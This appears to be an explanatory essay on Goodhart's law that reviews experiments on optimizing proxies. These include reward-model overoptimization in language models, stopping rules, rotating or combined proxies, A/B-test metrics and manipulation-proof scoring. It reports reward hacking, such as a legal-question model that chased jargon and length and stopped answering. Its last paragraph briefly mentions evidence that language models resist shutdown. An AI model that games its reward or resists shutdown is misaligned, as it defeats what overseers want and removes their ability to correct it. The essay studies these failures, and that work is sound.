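Researchers who predict Dutch births can check their predictions after three years, but people who rely on a proxy usually can't check it against the goal even later, because the goal is always hard to measure. A school may see its test scores rise for years without knowing when learning stopped rising with them. Machine learning is one of the few fields where researchers can optimize a proxy as hard as they like and measure both the proxy and the goal throughout.

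### Watching the goal turn down

An early experiment of this kind used language models from the GPT-3 family. Developers often train such models using grades from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The grades are a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human judgements to track the goal itself, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its grades the "gold" score. The large model chose between the answers in 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models on these choices and used their grades as the proxy.

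The experimenters optimized for the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest grade. This is selection, since the language model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, which is intervention, training changes the language model so that it writes answers with higher grades.

To measure how far each method had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much a distribution differs from the one it started as. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

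R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The peak comes at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score under best-of-n then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the score falls only to 1.16. If a better proxy halves β, the peak moves to d = 5, and reaching it would take about 200 billion answers. A moderate improvement in the proxy can therefore keep best-of-n from reaching the downturn, though reinforcement learning may still reach it because it moves a model much further from where it started.

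Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. Training on four times as many comparisons also gave a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Regression to the mean with normal errors would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where extra length helps.

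The main weakness of the experiment is that the "gold" score was also a model's output. The experiment measured how one program's grades drifted from another's, and reward models may share mistakes that people would notice. It also didn't account for the fact that people's choices can differ from what they want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves too, although the "gold" score again came from a model, this time GPT-4. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

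Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used legal questions with known yes-or-no answers, so judging correctness did not depend on a model's opinion. They trained a language model with a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose steadily, but on 320 test questions the share of correct answers fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%. The model had mostly stopped answering, giving an answer in the required format 11% of the time, down from 90% before training.

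The cause may simply be a length limit. The experiment cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the responses grew until they reached this limit, so the last line, which should have contained the answer, was often missing. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid answering.

### Stopping early

If the goal rises before it falls, the simplest remedy is to stop optimising near the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines when this is possible without measuring the goal. The researchers used small artificial worlds, such as grids in which a program moves from square to square collecting rewards. They drew true rewards at random, paired them with proxies that ranged from very similar to unrelated, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then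 fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on the choice of worlds and rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how often real proxies fail, but it shows that an imperfect proxy doesn't always cause this drop.

Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a school values vocabulary and writing equally but uses vocabulary alone as its proxy. On a graph with vocabulary on the horizontal axis and writing on the vertical one, the proxy improves fastest to the right, and the goal improves fastest up and to the right, at a 45° angle to the proxy's direction. While the school has spare time, it can move to the right, and both the proxy and the goal rise. Eventually it reaches the edge of what is possible and can raise vocabulary only by moving along that edge. If each further point of vocabulary then lowers writing by two points, the goal falls by one point, but if it lowers writing by only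 half a point, the goal keeps rising.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires the proxy and an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the goal. The optimiser should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the school's case, the steepest gain is 1 and θ is 45°, so the threshold is sin 45°, or 0.71. If raising vocabulary by one point lowers writing by two, the school moves a distance of √5 for one point of proxy, a gain of 0.45 per unit, so it should stop. If writing falls by only half a point, the gain is 0.89 and the school can continue.

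The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. To see why it loses reward, suppose pupils could learn more words only by writing more, with two points of writing for each point of vocabulary. The gain is again 0.45 per unit, so the rule would require stopping, even though the goal would rise by three points for each point of vocabulary. A slowdown in the proxy indicates that the path has turned away from the proxy's direction, but not whether it has turned towards the goal or away from it.

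The rule also fails if θ is too small, and the result can then be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, and recommend their method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far to optimise a proxy built from a given number of human comparisons, since the point where further optimisation starts to harm the goal must depend on that number.

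Developers commonly penalise a model for moving away from its original version, which is a softer form of early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of early stopping in their experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, developers still have to know how large to make the penalty.

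Neth discusses a more informal rule, "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy they have, stop if things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. They only need to know whether the goal is rising or falling, not its exact value.

How well this works depends on how soon they find out. In the earlier example, where x hours of practice tests a week add 10x − x² points of learning, a ministry could add one hour each year and stop at the first decline. If it sees the results at once, it stops at 6 hours, where the gain is 24 points, one below the peak. If the results take three years to appear, schools will be giving 9 hours by the time the ministry notices, and the gain will have fallen to 9 points. Stopping slightly late does little harm on a smooth curve, because the curve is nearly flat around the peak, but it can do a lot of harm where there is a sudden break.

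### Replacing the proxy as it wears out

Instead of stopping, developers can collect new human judgements and train a new reward model on the answers that the language model now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve. If k reward models in turn each cover an equal part of the distance d, the gold score for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance where a single proxy would peak, using two proxies in turn raises the gold score by 69% (log 2), whatever the values of α and β. The peak score doubles and occurs at twice the distance. These gains are probably overestimates, because the calculation assumes that each new proxy is as good as the first and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. Even if the assumptions hold, replacing the proxy does not reduce regression to the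 mean, because a new proxy with the same amount of random error is just as likely to give high scores by luck.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a changing proxy can even lead to the best possible state in their resource model. At each moment, the proxy should contain the features for which a little more resource would help the goal most and least, and all other features should stay fixed. In their website example, where engagement had reached 7 and well-being had fallen to 1, such a proxy would move resources back from engagement to well-being. But as Neth points out, the designers would need to measure every feature and its effect on the goal, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

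Replacing a proxy is harder when people react to each new rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated a decision-maker who scores people on three behaviours, one of which is very informative but easy to fake. After each round of faking, the decision-maker fits a new rule to all the data so far. A standard rule has a squared error of only 0.27 if nobody fakes anything. The table shows the errors once people respond.

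| Rule | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Standard rule, fitted to honest behaviour | 3,961 |
| After refitting once | 626 |
| After refitting twice | 8.4 |
| After refitting three times | 4.4 |
| After refitting 100 times | 2.1 |
| After refitting 1,000 times | 1.96 |
| Rule that allows for faking from the start | 1.94 |

The researchers chose this example to show how badly standard methods can fail. Most of the damage was over after two refits, but a lender might not survive the first two rounds. Refitting to the latest round alone worked even worse. The weight on the easily faked behaviour kept swinging between high and low, and the rule never settled.

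### Combining several proxies

Using several proxies at once can help because a trick that raises one may not raise the others. Drilling the 40 words on a vocabulary test does little to improve a pupil's essays, so a school that requires good results on both is harder to fool. Averaging several proxies also reduces random error. In the earlier example, where the goal and the error both have a variance of 1, a pupil who scores 3 on one test has an expected goal value of 1.5. A pupil who averages 3 on four tests with independent errors has an expected goal value of 2.4.

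The benefit is much smaller if the tests share their errors. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, four tests give an expected value of only 1.85, and even an unlimited number would give no more than 2.

Sahoo and Shenk's proxy combined citations, jargon and length, but optimising it still went badly because all three measured how much an answer looked like legal writing. Another check on appearance would not have helped much. They tested whether the case names in the trained model's answers had a plausible form, and all of them did. To find out whether the cases existed, someone would have had to look them up in a database.

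Neth mentions that machine-learning researchers already use sets of proxies, and cites a modestly titled 2023 paper by Coste and colleagues, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A set can still omit something important that nobody can measure. To choose a good set, people need to know how each proxy might fail and whether the others would fail in the same way.

### Checking against a direct measure

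A school that can't measure every pupil's whole vocabulary may be able to do so for a sample of pupils. If vocabularies have a standard deviation of 2,000 words, a thorough test of 100 randomly chosen pupils will typically give the school's average to within about 200 words. The difference between two such samples, one taken before a new policy and one after, will typically be right to within about 280 words, which is easily accurate enough to distinguish a real gain of 2,750 words per pupil from drilling that taught each pupil ten. Sampling works best if teachers don't know in advance which pupils will take the thorough test.

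The direct measure can mislead too. Sahoo and Shenk tracked correctness during training by giving 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. This score stayed near zero while the model stopped answering most questions. Before training, it answered 50% of the test questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, it answered 7.2% correctly and 3.7% incorrectly, for an average of about 0.035. A model that mostly guesses scores nearly the same as one that says nothing, so the researchers also needed to track the share of questions answered.

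Technology companies have a practical reason to check their proxies. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product. The company may care whether people still use the product months later, but it wants to decide within days, so it looks at early signs such as clicks. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Zhang and colleagues at Netflix of 200 tests with 1,098 versions. Predictions based on the first 14 days were consistent with the results after 63 days 95% of the time. When the 14-day data supported launching a change, the 63-day data also did in 79% of cases. This is good evidence for short-term proxies, although 63 days may also be too short to show what a company ultimately cares about.

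Amudala proposes a score for how reliably a proxy measured early in a test predicts the long-term effect. The score combines the correlation between early and long-term effects across tests, how often the two have the same sign, and how often the early effect within a group of users has the opposite sign to the long-term effect for all users. In 80 simulated tests built from advertising and video data, decisions based on the best proxies agreed with the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time on average.

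That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a company that always launched would have done equally well. Launching was the right decision in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests. The 50 advertising tests were also random slices of a single trial, so their results differed only by chance and cannot show whether a proxy separates good changes from bad ones.

Looking at groups of users separately is still sensible. In the video data, the early effect within a group went the "wrong" way 68% of the time, compared with 13% in the advertising data. But some of those groups may have reacted differently from users as a whole, in which case the proxy was accurate for them. To find out, a company has to compare each group's early results with that group's long-term results.

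### Scores that allow for manipulation

A decision-maker who knows how people will respond to a score can allow for this in advance. As in the earlier model of gaming, suppose that a score pays β for each unit of some behaviour and that faking a units costs ½ca², so that a person adds β/c units. An ordinary linear model chooses its weights to fit people's natural behaviour, x. A manipulation-proof model chooses α and β to make the average of

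(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

as small as possible, where y is the right decision for each person. It gives up some accuracy on honest data in return for accuracy after people have responded. The constant α can remove a rise that is the same for everyone, so the difficulty, as before, is that c differs between people.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested such rules in Kenya, where lenders use records of phone use to decide who gets credit. They built an app that recorded phone use and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi. In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, so the app recorded how they normally used their phones. In other weeks it paid them to change one thing, such as the number of texts they sent. The researchers also ran focus groups to find the best ways of faking each behaviour, since people would probably discover these in time.

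In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it guessed, for example, that a participant had a high income. The experimenters randomly varied whether it used a standard rule or a manipulation-proof one, and whether participants could see the formula. According to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the paper, disclosing the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 23% and that of manipulation-proof rules by 9.3%. The manipulation-proof rules therefore avoided 59% of the loss that disclosure caused under standard rules, with a standard error of about 19 percentage points.

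The goals were hard to predict even when people weren't faking their behaviour. In the 2020 version, a rule based on three behaviours explained about 2% of the variation in income in new data, and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence test scores. So the experiment is weak evidence that phone records reveal who is rich, but better evidence that allowing for manipulation makes a rule more stable. Like the earlier model of gaming, the method also leaves out real improvement, such as studying for an exam.

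The decision-maker has to know what each behaviour costs to fake. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) put the value of c, in US cents, at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. In the formula above, a reward of one cent each would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Obtaining these figures took weeks of paying people to distort their behaviour, which few organisations would do.

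Asking people hypothetical survey questions may sometimes be enough. The appendix compares rules based on their answers with rules based on the experimental costs. The table gives the errors the researchers' model predicts for guesses about income.

| Rule | Error if the formula is secret | Error if people know the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Costs from the survey | $3.58 | $3.64 |
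| Costs from the experiment | $3.58 | $3.59 |

The survey gave about four-fifths of the improvement that the experiment did. But for guesses about intelligence, the survey-based rule was no better than the standard one. These results come from a model of behaviour, not from people who faced the survey-based rules.

People vary in how they respond to a formula they know. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* notes that when the Kenyan participants knew the formula, they tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts.

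*Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* considers a decision-maker who knows only some of the ways in which people could change their behaviour, and judges each rule by how it would do in the worst case. For any non-linear rule, some linear rule does at least as well by this standard. This is an argument for simple scores even when the real relationships aren't linear. But the worst-case result may still be poor, and finding the best linear rule is computationally hard in general.

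### Neth's dilemma

Neth presents the choice of what to maximise as a dilemma. A "broad" description of the goal, which includes everything that matters, is too complicated to write down and use. A "narrow" one, such as money or test scores, is easy to use but eventually fails under pressure. People use proxies because they lack certain knowledge, and most of the remedies seem to require that same knowledge.

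Neth argues that we can't avoid the choice by starting from preferences and requiring only that they be consistent. A standard result in decision theory is that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximising some function, so they never have to write the function down. But Neth considers consistency far too weak a requirement, because someone who consistently maximises test scores meets it, and so could an AI system that kills everyone.

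I think the dilemma is real but less severe than it sounds, because a remedy usually needs much less than a full description of the goal. A ministry that knows learning is falling can stop a harmful policy without being able to say how to weigh learning against health. A hundred thorough vocabulary tests can show that a whole school's score is misleading. Neth also accepts that using a proxy may be fine for people who don't optimise too hard.

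Neth objects that even the direction of change is difficult to know. Effects may be delayed, and a decline may have another cause. Learning could fall because of an epidemic even though the policy was helping. Experiments can largely solve the problem of other causes. If a ministry adds practice tests in a random half of its schools, an epidemic should affect both halves about equally, and the difference between them shows what the tests did. But an experiment can't make slow effects appear sooner or detect effects the ministry doesn't measure. For example, drilled pupils might come to hate reading, which a vocabulary test wouldn't reveal.

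People also need to be able to stop pursuing a proxy once they know they should. A government may have legal or institutional reasons to keep a target that has begun to do harm. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist being switched off, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still thinks it is easier to build a system that lets people switch it off than to find the right proxy for every situation.
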